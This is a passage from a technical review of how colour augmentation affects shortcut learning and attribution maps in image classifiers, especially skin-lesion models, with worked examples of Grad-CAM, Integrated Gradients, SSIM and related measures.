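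The closest thing to colour augmentation in the study is style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the textures and colours of a painting. Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, which networks use as a sign of a carton. The researchers kept a network's feature layers fixed and retrained its last layer with style transfer. Adding a watermark to the test images then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without style transfer. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the extra six points amount to three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy about as much with style transfer (25.9 points) as without it (25.4 points).

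Li and colleagues suggest that style transfer leaves the watermark prominent, or even makes it stand out more, so it remains useful to the network. They base this on how the altered images look, which doesn't show whether the network's attribution map moved towards the watermark.

### Three cues in a linear model

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses a simplified model to work out when suppressing one shortcut causes new errors. Each cue in an image points to one of two labels. The labels are equally common, and among images with the same label, the cues vary independently of each other. A logistic regression trained on unlimited data then gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds,

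weight = ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of training images in which the cue points to the correct label. A cue that is right half the time has a weight of 0. To find the margin for an image, add the weights of the cues that point to the correct label and subtract the weights of those that don't. The model is right if the margin is positive.

Suppose a sign of disease predicts the correct label in 90% of training images (weight 2.20), a camera's tint in 95% (weight 2.94), and the presence or absence of a ruler in 92% (weight 2.44). Augmentation that completely randomises the tint lowers its weight to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The table covers the images in which the disease sign predicts the correct label.

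| Misleading cue | Share of training images | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 7.58 | 4.64 |
| Tint | 4.1% | 1.70 | 4.64 |
| Ruler | 6.8% | 2.70 | −0.245 |
| Tint and ruler | 0.4% | −3.19 | −0.245 |

When only the ruler was misleading, the original model was right because the tint happened to support the disease sign. Randomising the tint removes that support, so the model gets these images wrong. The worst-case margin still improves from −3.19 to −0.245, which raises the probability of the correct label from 4% to 44%. Alavi proves both results in general. Randomising another shortcut never makes the worst group of images less accurate. But a group in which that shortcut pointed to the correct label changes from right to wrong whenever its margin was positive and no larger than the shortcut's weight. Here the margin was 2.70 and the weight was 2.94.

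Augmentation also changes each cue's share of the total weight. Before augmentation, the tint accounts for 39%, the ruler for 32% and the disease sign for 29%. Afterwards, the ruler has 53% and the disease sign 47%. The ruler now outweighs the disease sign whenever the two disagree, so the model's answers depend on the ruler alone. An attribution map that reflected these shares would still show the lesion much more prominently than before, and a developer might take that as a success.

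The consequences depend on where the model is used. If a new clinic's tint matched the correct label only 10% of the time, the original model would be 84% accurate and the retrained one 92%. If staff at another clinic included rulers at random, the original model would be 92.5% accurate and the retrained one no better than chance. These figures exaggerate the switch because each cue in this example is either right or wrong, whereas real cues vary in strength.

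Randomising the ruler as well would leave only the disease sign, which is right 90% of the time at every clinic. But it isn't always necessary to randomise every shortcut. Alavi shows that the model correctly classifies all images with a correct disease sign if the sign's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts. If the sign were right 95% of the time, its weight of 2.94 would exceed the ruler's 2.44, and randomising the tint alone would be enough.

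Weaker augmentation causes fewer new errors but leaves the model relying more on the old shortcut. If the software randomises the tint in only half of the training images, as in Saha and colleagues' method, the tint still indicates the correct class 72.5% of the time, and the model still gives it a weight of 0.97. The margin for images with a misleading ruler is then 0.72, so the model still classifies them correctly. In Alavi's simulations, only 35% of the predicted new errors appeared when half of the training data were altered.

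The assumption that the cues vary independently is unrealistic for medical images. If one clinic uses both the yellow camera and the rulers, the two cues carry much the same information, so a network that loses the tint can get that information from the ruler. Its predictions on images from the same clinics might hardly change, while its map moves from the whole picture to the edge of the frame.

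A test on composite photographs supports the basic mechanism. Alavi pasted cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of the images, so that both the background and the watermark helped predict whether a bird was a landbird or a waterbird. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. It also raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

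### Edits that damage the disease sign

So far, the augmentation has changed only the shortcut. Hue jitter can also produce false accepts, such as a melanoma whose blue-grey pigment has turned brown. Such images teach the network that the disease sign is less reliable than it really is. If a share *δ* of the training images has a reversed sign, the sign appears to be right in

*p*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *p*)*δ*

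of them. With one remaining shortcut that is right in a share *r* of images, the sign keeps the larger weight as long as *δ* is below

*δ*\* = (*p* − *r*) / (2*p* − 1).

For *p* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.70, the limit is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. At this limit, the sign appears to be right in only 70% of the images, the same as the shortcut. Above it, the shortcut has the larger weight and determines the prediction whenever the two conflict. If no shortcut remained, the limit would be 0.50. With the 92% ruler, no rate is tolerable, because the ruler outweighs the sign even without false accepts.

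The formula assumes that a false accept fully reverses the sign. Colour jitter often has a weaker effect, such as fading blue-grey pigment to neutral grey. If the altered sign were still right half the time, the limit in this example would double to 0.50.

Class imbalance has the opposite effect and lowers the limit. When one diagnosis is rarer, the model favours the common one, and the evidence for the rare diagnosis has to overcome that as well. If 30% of the lesions were malignant, the limit would fall from 25% to about 7%. Alavi added this correction only after the bird experiment had contradicted the original formula, so it explains that failure after the fact rather than having predicted it. With the watermark left in place, the original formula gave a limit of 10% false accepts and the corrected one gave 3%. A rate of 5% lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%.

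One false accept can be enough to make the network rely on the remaining shortcut if that shortcut is right in every training image. The network can't use the disease sign to fit the damaged image, but it can use the shortcut to fit all the data. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, a single false accept reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero within 873 training steps. A sufficiently strong penalty on large weights prevented this, and a genuine training image in which the shortcut failed would also prevent it.

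### A tint among four planted shortcuts

Alavi also tested the theory on a deep network with a colour shortcut. The network had to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs 32 pixels wide. Alavi added four shortcuts to the images: a white or black patch in one corner, a slight red or blue tint over the whole image, a green or magenta border, and a faint grating of horizontal or vertical stripes. The tint raised one colour channel by about 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each shortcut matched the correct animal in 95% of the training images.

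The table gives the average change in the network's output, in log-odds, when one shortcut switches from indicating the correct label to indicating the wrong one. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst combination of misleading shortcuts.

| Shortcuts randomised | Patch | Tint | Border | Grating | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.52 | 3.56 | 7.37 | 3.56 | 0.0% |
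| Tint | 6.91 | 0.19 | 7.04 | 5.74 | 0.0% |
| Patch, border and grating | 0.06 | 3.14 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 22.1% |
| All four | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 70.9% |

Randomising the tint almost eliminated its effect, and the effect of the grating rose from 3.56 to 5.74. When Alavi swapped the cats and dogs but left the shortcuts in place, the network's predictions still matched the shortcuts every time. Only randomising all four shortcuts made it rely mainly on the animal, and its accuracy on ordinary test images then fell from 99.2% to 73.0%.

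Part of the grating's rise comes from one unusual run among the five without augmentation, in which the network barely used the grating (an effect of 0.16). The other four runs averaged about 4.4, so the typical increase was probably smaller than the one in the table. The scale of the outputs also varies between runs, so shares are a safer comparison. The grating's share of the four effects rose from 16% to 29%, while the patch and the border each gained no more than two percentage points.

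The tint and the grating both cover the whole picture, while the patch and the border each cover only part of it. The network therefore replaced one shortcut mainly with another that covers the same area, so the region it relies on may have hardly moved. Alavi recorded changes in the output but did not compare attribution maps, so the experiment did not measure this.

The wider pattern matched the theory well but not perfectly. Alavi compared accuracy before and after randomising each shortcut, for every combination of the others. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. However, some groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points on average. Many of the animals were hard to recognise, and shortcuts that happened to be right had been helping the model classify those images correctly. False accepts also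 lowered accuracy gradually instead of suddenly at a limit.

The theory describes a linear model with independent cues, and neither it nor the experiments use medical data, so they are not direct evidence about skin images. Alavi, the preprint's only author, discloses that AI tools helped formulate the theorems, draft the proofs and design the experiments. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for suppressing several shortcuts in transformers, describes the effect of interactions between shortcuts as unknown and suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce a model's reliance on a strong one.

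The planted tint was also much easier to randomise than a real one. Alavi redrew it as red or blue with equal probability, which removed all the tint's information about the label without changing the animal or the other shortcuts. Colour jitter on a skin photograph usually leaves some of the camera's tint detectable and also changes the lesion's pigment, which is a sign of disease. The remaining tint and the altered pigment would therefore both affect which regions the network relies on.

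## Measuring whether the attended regions moved

To test whether colour augmentation moves the regions a model relies on, researchers need a method for drawing attribution maps and a measure for comparing them. The two most common methods are Grad-CAM, which scores broad regions, and Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. In a ResNet-50 with an input 224 pixels wide, there are 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. Grad-CAM combines them in four steps:

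1. Pass the image through the network. Record each feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> and the score *y* for one class, such as melanoma, before the network converts it into a probability.
2. Calculate the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> for every cell, which measures how fast the score rises as the cell's value rises.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each feature map to get its weight, *α*<sub>k</sub> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>.
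4. Add up the weighted feature maps, replace negative totals with 0, and enlarge the result to the size of the image: *M* = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *α*<sub>k</sub>*A*<sup>k</sup>).

Suppose one feature map responds to irregular pigment. It has a value of 4 on the lesion and 0 elsewhere, and a weight of 0.5. Another responds to a yellow tint, with a value of 3 in every cell and a weight of 0.4. The lesion then scores 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 and the background 1.2. If colour augmentation lowered the tint's weight to 0, the lesion would score 2.0 and the background 0.

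Whether the change is visible depends on how the software scales the map. Dividing by the highest score gives a background of 0.375 before augmentation and 0 after it. But many programs stretch the map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which makes the two maps identical even though the network has stopped using the tint.

Each of the grid's 49 cells covers 32 × 32 pixels, so Grad-CAM also can't separate the thin marks of a ruler from the skin between them.

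### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x*′, often plain black. It creates a series of blends between the two and calculates the gradient of the class score *f* with respect to each pixel value in every blend. It then averages those gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and in the baseline:

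IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*<sub>i</sub> d*t*.

The gradient is averaged over the blends because the gradient at the image alone can miss important evidence. Suppose the class score rises by 0.01 for each unit of a pixel's brightness up to 100, then stays constant. At a brightness of 200, the gradient is 0. Over the blends from 0 to 200, the gradient is 0.01 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.005. The pixel's score is therefore 200 × 0.005 = 1, which is the amount it added to the class score. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

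With a black baseline, the almost black pixels in a dark lesion score close to 0 however much the network relies on their darkness, because they barely differ from the baseline. A different baseline would give a different map for the same network.

The method scores the red, green and blue values separately, which could give some information about colour. If a network measured yellowness as 0.01 × (*R* − *B*), a pixel of (200, 150, 100) would score +2 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue. Most software merges the three scores into one number before drawing the map, so the map doesn't show that red and blue had opposite signs.

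### Measures of movement

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps *M* and *N* through their means *μ*, variances *σ*² and covariance *σ*<sub>MN</sub>, which is positive when both maps tend to be high in the same places:

SSIM = (2*μ*<sub>M</sub>*μ*<sub>N</sub> + *C*₁)(2*σ*<sub>MN</sub> + *C*₂) / [(*μ*<sub>M</sub>² + *μ*<sub>N</sub>² + *C*₁)(*σ*<sub>M</sub>² + *σ*<sub>N</sub>² + *C*₂)].

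Identical maps score 1. The constants prevent division by numbers close to 0. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) sets them to 0.01 and 0.03 for maps with values between 0 and 1.

If a doctor has outlined the lesion, researchers can also measure where a map lies relative to it. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union, the number of cells in both the attended region and the lesion divided by the number in at least one of them. This requires a cut-off for the attended region, such as the highest-scoring 10% of cells. Another measure is the share of map energy, the sum of the scores inside the lesion divided by the sum over the whole image, which needs no cut-off.

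The table shows all three measures for an invented image of 100 cells, 20 of which are lesion. The original map gives 10 of the lesion cells a score of 1 and every other cell 0. SSIM compares each new map with the original, with the formula applied once to the whole image.

| New map | SSIM | Overlap with lesion | Energy in lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Moves to the other half of the lesion | 0.05 | 0.50 | 100% |
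| Moves entirely to a ruler | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Half of it moves to the ruler | 0.52 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Spreads over the whole lesion | 0.57 | 1.00 | 100% |

SSIM measures how much a map changed but not whether the change was an improvement. It gives the same score to a move within the lesion as to a move onto the ruler. Neither lesion-based measure detects a move within the lesion, so a study of colour augmentation needs at least one measure of each kind.

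The share of energy also depends on the size of the lesion. A map with the same score everywhere would put 20% of its energy in this lesion, but 70% in one that filled 70% of the frame. Scaling affects the share too. If the lesion in the Grad-CAM example covered 20 of 100 cells, removing the tint would raise the lesion's share from 40% to 100%. Software that first set the lowest score to 0 would report 100% with or without the tint.

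### Recolouring an image and retraining a network

Some studies compare a network's attribution maps for an image and a recoloured copy to test whether recolouring changes the map. Others compare maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with colour augmentation and one without, to test whether augmentation changed the regions the network uses.

A good result on one test is only weak evidence of a good result on the other. A network that relied entirely on a ruler could have a perfectly stable map, because recolouring the picture does not move the ruler. Training with colour jitter could also produce a network whose maps are very stable but mark a different place from the original network's maps.

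The retraining test also needs a control for random variation between training runs. Developers usually start training from partly random weights and show the images in random order, so two networks trained by the same method can have different maps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, describe this variation as a known problem with attribution maps. A fair test would compare several networks trained with colour jitter and several trained without it, to check whether maps differ more between the two groups than within them.

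Daroya and colleagues designed a measure, also called COSE, that mostly concerns the stability of maps. Its first component, consistency, is the average SSIM between the maps of an image and an altered copy when the network gives both the same label. For a rotated or flipped copy, the software reverses the change before comparing the maps. The second component, sensitivity, is the average of 1 − SSIM when the label changes, either because the image changed or because the researchers used a version of the network from earlier in its training. COSE is their harmonic mean:

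COSE = 2 × sensitivity × consistency / (sensitivity + consistency) × 100%.

A method that drew the same map for every image would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE would be 0. Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five collections of non-medical images. Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE, 64.7%, compared with 61.3% for Integrated Gradients. On photographs of bird species, which often differ only in small details, Grad-CAM scored 44% with a ResNet-50 and Integrated Gradients scored 60%. Skin lesions can also differ in small details, so Grad-CAM's overall lead may not carry over to dermatology.

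COSE assumes that if a network's answer stays the same, its map should too. That assumption can fail when the network uses a shortcut. In Alavi's linear model, the answer could stay correct even when the tint changed from evidence for the label to evidence against it. An accurate map should show that change, and COSE would therefore give it a lower consistency score.

### The right region with the wrong evidence

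An attribution map scores locations, and one location can hold several kinds of evidence. If a network relied on a camera's tint but detected it only from the lesion's pixels, its map would match a doctor's outline perfectly, with all its energy inside the lesion. Measures of overlap or energy cannot detect this error, but a counterfactual test that recolours the lesion can.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, found signs of a similar problem in eye photographs. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the paler cup at its centre. The size of the disc alone isn't a sign of the disease. The researchers trained networks on full or partly hidden images from a collection of 1,345 photographs taken with three cameras. On photographs set aside for testing, networks that could see only the disc had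 an AUC of 0.78. Networks that could see everything except the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle also hid the disc's outline. These results suggest that the networks depended on the right region.

The researchers then changed the size of the visible area around the disc. Enlarging it slightly in only the glaucoma images raised the disc-only networks' AUC to 1.0, so apparent size strongly affected their predictions. An attribution map that highlighted the disc would not show this. The experiment doesn't prove that networks trained on full photographs use disc size, because the black mask gave the disc-only networks an unusually clear outline.

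Masking gave a very different result on chest X-rays. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to recognise five conditions using 93,203 images from the Spanish PadChest collection. When a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the AUC was still at least 0.74 for every condition. Networks trained on full images also did better with the lungs hidden than with everything else hidden. A radiology resident could identify only 2 of 35 cases when the lungs and the rectangle around them were hidden.

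The region outside the lungs is relevant to some diagnoses, because it includes the heart, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. However, the networks trained with a rectangle covering the lungs had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on X-rays from another collection, which supports the shortcut explanation. The researchers had varied brightness by factors of 0.7 to 1.1 during training, so moderate intensity augmentation did not prevent the networks from using these shortcut cues. Without a comparison trained at constant brightness, it is unclear whether the augmentation reduced the networks' use of them.

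Sourget and colleagues also drew maps with SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions and recording how the prediction changes. Some maps for an enlarged heart highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker, which is easy to recognise as a shortcut. Others highlighted the edges of the X-ray for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues caution that SHAP may miss shortcuts that cover the entire image, such as a scanner's noise. A camera's tint also covers the entire image, so SHAP may miss it too.

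### Maps of networks with known shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what the network mainly relies on and can check whether its maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to estimate the stage of bone development, and they added a hospital tag to every image from one age group. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

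To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of those images moved to the class associated with the shortcut, and a normal network had to stay below 10%. They then used SSIM to compare maps. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the ideal map marks only the tag. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that removes negative signals as it works back through the network.

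| Maps compared | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging, because maps of the shortcut network highlighted the tag. But in the second row, maps of the normal network also partly highlighted it, although adding a tag hardly ever changed that network's prediction. If maps still highlighted a calibration patch after colour augmentation, that would therefore be weak evidence that the network still used it.

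The last row is the closest to a retraining test, because it compares two networks on the same unaltered images. With Integrated Gradients, their maps were only weakly similar. But a developer can't tell from this difference which network has the shortcut, and some of the difference may come from ordinary variation between networks. Finding out how much would require the same similarity measurement for pairs of normal networks.

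None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. This matters for colour because a tint is more like a blur than a tag, in that it has no edges of its own and is easy to overlook. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not test a tint, and their blur affected only the background, so a map at least had a specific area to highlight.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for shortcut networks was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the median in the SmoothGrad group. Only the group given both the warning and results from TCAV rejected the shortcut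 networks, with a median of 2. TCAV tests whether a network responds to a concept chosen in advance, such as the tag, and does not draw a map.

The maps can contain useful information even when human readers perform poorly with them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain a substantial amount of information about whether a network depends on a shortcut, but in a form people can't see. The choice of explanation method also matters. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, examined whether these methods can detect spurious correlations. Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP because Sun's team had found that it worked better than gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM on medical images with shortcuts.

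### Comparing rankings across many images

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a method that compares maps statistically instead of relying on people to interpret them. It uses three networks. The test network is the one under investigation. The attribute network predicts the property that might be a shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The baseline network diagnoses the disease but learns from data in which that property does not predict the diagnosis.

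The software divides each image into regions, averages the attribution scores in each one and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all test images gives a profile for each network. If the test network relies on the shortcut, its profile should resemble that of the attribute network more than the shared baseline can explain. The researchers measure this with a partial correlation, which can be written as

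*ρ* = (*r*<sub>TA</sub> − *r*<sub>TB</sub>*r*<sub>AB</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>TB</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>AB</sub>²)],

where T, A and B are the test, attribute and baseline networks and each *r* is the correlation between two profiles. If *r*<sub>TA</sub> = 0.8, *r*<sub>TB</sub> = 0.6 and *r*<sub>AB</sub> = 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.72. Only a small part of the resemblance comes from regions that the baseline network also uses.

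One experiment trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays. In the training data, all but 25 of the 5,000 patients with fluid were women, and all but 25 of the 5,000 without it were men. The partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on how the researchers divided the image. The correlation fell towards 0 as they added more exceptions to weaken the link between sex and disease.

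Retraining on different data therefore changed the maps in the expected direction. Testing the network's internal features would not have revealed this change, because a simple classifier could identify sex from those features with an AUC of 0.92 when the link was strongest and 0.91 when the data were balanced. The network still encoded sex but apparently relied on it less, as its better accuracy on the worst-performing group also suggested.

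Similar rankings still don't prove that two networks use the same property. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may help networks recognise sex. In an upright patient, fluid often collects in the lower chest, where that shadow can fall, so the same region could hold evidence of both sex and fluid. The baseline network should correct for some of this overlap, but only if it uses the region in the same way.

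To test colour augmentation with OSCAR, a researcher could replace the sex predictor with a network that identifies the camera. If jitter reduced reliance on camera cues, a classifier trained with jitter should have a lower partial correlation. Skin images would need different regions, because OSCAR requires the same body part to appear in roughly the same place in every image, and lesions vary in size and position. Regions defined by the lesion, such as its centre, border and surrounding skin, might work. A tint across the whole image would still be difficult to detect, because the camera network might not rely on any region more than the others.

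### Maps under colour changes

The most direct measurements of how maps respond to colour changes come from everyday photographs. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) selected 500 ImageNet pictures. For each network, they analysed only the pictures it classified correctly, which left 391 for their main ResNet-50. They changed brightness, hue and saturation in small steps until the probability of the correct label had fallen by about 10%. At each step, they calculated the correlation between the new map and the original.

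Their stability score divides the average correlation over the whole range of changes by the network's average probability over the same range, after shifting both to start at 1. If the correlation averaged 0.6 and the probability 0.95, the score would be 0.63. A score below 1 means the map is less stable than the prediction. The table includes rotation for comparison; the researchers rotated the original map to match before comparing the two maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network one layer at a time to divide its output among the pixels. The table shows the most stable of the three versions of this method tested.

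| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 |

Colour changes disturbed the maps less than rotation did, but the measured effect depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same network and pictures, hue shifts appeared to move the attended region considerably with Integrated Gradients but barely with Guided Backpropagation. The study did not include Grad-CAM, the method most likely to appear in a medical paper.

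A stable map isn't necessarily accurate. Tětková and Hansen also blacked out the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label fell. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on this test, and they cite earlier work showing that its maps depend little on the network and partly reconstruct the image. That could explain why Adebayo and colleagues found its maps so similar for networks with and without the shortcut. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well on both tests, which makes it a better candidate for measuring whether the attended regions moved.

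The researchers assumed that a colour change should not change the map if it does not change the label. This is reasonable for most photographs of everyday objects, but in skin images hue can be part of the diagnosis. If a shift turns a melanoma's blue-grey area brown, an accurate map might need to change.

Tětková and Hansen also compared two ResNet-50 networks to see how training affects the stability of the maps. One was trained with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change of random strength to each image, and the other with only random cropping, flipping and erasing. When they varied the brightness of the test images, the two networks' maps were almost equally stable. They conclude that training with augmentation does not solve the problem of unstable maps.

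This result can't show what colour jitter does to the regions a model uses. TrivialAugment includes geometric changes as well as colour changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate colour. The researchers also compared each network's maps only with other maps from the same network, so the two networks could have been equally stable while relying on different parts of the image.

*Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) comes closer to the retraining question because it compares networks trained with different augmentations. It measures how well each network's explanations match people's judgements, how faithfully they reflect the network, and how many recognisable concepts the network contains. Tětková and Hansen summarise its finding as evidence that augmentation during training affects interpretability. However, the augmentations in its title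 combine parts of several images, as CutMix does, so they change shapes and objects as well as colours. In medical images, an explanation could also highlight the region a doctor would choose while the network relies on a tint inside the lesion.

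## What colour augmentation does to accuracy and robustness

If augmentation trains a classifier to ignore colour, the classifier loses any diagnostic information that colour provided. The size of this loss depends on the disease and on how well shape and texture can replace colour. The benefit of augmentation depends on how much the colours of new images differ from those of the training images.

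### Reading skin images in greyscale

Doctors can diagnose many skin lesions without seeing their colour. In *The role of color and morphologic characteristics in dermoscopic diagnosis*, Bajaj, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) showed dermoscopic images of 40 lesions to 158 people attending a dermoscopy course. Most were practising or training in dermatology, with a median of two years' experience of dermoscopy. Twenty lesions appeared once, ten in colour and ten in greyscale, and the other twenty appeared in both.

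The researchers compared the versions with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct diagnosis in colour by the odds in greyscale. If participants were right 60% of the time in greyscale, an odds ratio of 1.2 would mean 64% in colour. Before adjustment, participants did slightly worse in colour (odds ratio 0.8), but this partly reflects differences between lesions, since half appeared in only one version. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.0. For the lesions that appeared in both versions, it was 1.2, with a P value of 0.82.

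The data are too imprecise to establish Bajaj and colleagues' conclusion that structures and patterns, not colour, provide the main diagnostic clue. If the P value comes from a standard test, the odds ratio of 1.2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 6, so colour could have helped or hurt a great deal. Greyscale images also keep differences in lightness, so a nearly black area still stands out from brown pigment.

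The effect also varied with the diagnosis. Colour helped participants recognise squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels that is often bright red. Greyscale helped with dermatofibroma, a benign fibrous lump. The sample contained only two squamous cell carcinomas, four haemangiomas and four dermatofibromas, so the particular pictures may explain some of these differences. The researchers list no such difference for melanoma, but the sample contained only seven.

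*Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* reports a similar result for software, finding that altering the test images, even by removing their colour, made no significant difference to melanoma diagnosis. It also reports that ovoid nests, a sign of basal cell carcinoma, usually look blue-grey but can look brown through a dermatoscope that doesn't polarise its light. A classifier that required blue-grey would then miss them.

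### Networks retrained without colour

In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) studied how much networks need colour by removing one diagnostic feature at a time and retraining. They used 46,379 dermoscopic images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections, and tested on 10,426 held-out images from the same source and 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena. The Modena images contain few rulers or ink marks and no calibration patches.

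Besides converting images to greyscale, they covered the lesion's border with a thick black line, mirrored a quarter of the lesion to make it symmetrical, or rescaled every lesion to fill 80% of the frame. The most extreme alteration kept only the lesion's silhouette. They tested each network on images altered in the same way as its training images. The table gives the AUC for melanoma.

| Images | EfficientNet-B3, ISIC | EfficientNet-B3, Modena | ResNet-152, ISIC | ResNet-152, Modena |
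|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.967 | 0.798 | 0.957 | 0.787 |
| Greyscale | 0.956 | 0.767 | 0.942 | 0.686 |
| Border hidden | 0.961 | 0.790 | 0.946 | 0.756 |
| Symmetrical | 0.945 | 0.769 | 0.919 | 0.734 |
| Same size | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.955 | 0.766 |
| Silhouette only | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.850 | 0.688 |

Removing colour lowered the AUC by less than 0.02 on the ISIC images. On the Modena images, it lowered the AUC by about 0.03 for EfficientNet-B3 and about 0.10 for ResNet-152. The larger drop in Modena suggests that colour contains diagnostic information that applies to both sets of images. If colour had mainly been a shortcut peculiar to ISIC, removing it should have lowered the AUC most on ISIC and little or not at all in Modena. The greyscale networks may have compensated on ISIC with other cues that didn't work in Modena.

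This is only an inference, because the researchers report no margins of error and the size of the loss differed between the two networks. For ResNet-152, though, the loss was severe. Bolelli and colleagues also predicted melanoma without a classification network, using only the share of the frame that the lesion fills. That gave an AUC of 0.698 in Modena, slightly better than the greyscale ResNet-152.

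Even on ISIC images, the AUC understates differences that a patient might notice. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the original ResNet-152 missed 31% of melanomas and the greyscale version missed 42%. For EfficientNet-B3, the figures were 28% and 29%. A different threshold would change these rates, but the AUCs alone show little difference between the two networks.

The study also compares Grad-CAM maps for one example lesion. The original network's map highlighted the border, while the greyscale network's map highlighted the area inside the lesion where intensity varied most. Removing colour therefore seems to have moved the map from one medically relevant area to another. But the maps came from different networks and differently coloured versions of the image, so the example can't separate the effect of retraining from that of recolouring. Bolelli and colleagues also caution that readers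 can interpret such maps subjectively.

Bolelli and colleagues use their results to dispute claims that the ISIC data are strongly biased. Earlier researchers had found that networks could predict melanoma even when a black box hid the lesion, and Bolelli and colleagues argue that the size of the box reveals the size of the lesion. That explanation is plausible for the black boxes, but it doesn't account for the calibration patches, which changed most of the malignant predictions when Nauta and colleagues pasted them into images.

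Retraining shows how well a network can perform without colour, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) test reliance more directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppress shape, texture and colour in images, test both people and networks on the results, and reject the common view that convolutional networks inherently favour texture. *Revisiting the Shape-Bias in Dermoscopy* (2022) examines the same three features in skin images and criticises the trend of pushing networks towards shape alone to make them robust. If colour and texture help diagnosis, a classifier that ignored both would be robust to changes in them but less accurate.

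### Colour jitter in skin classifiers

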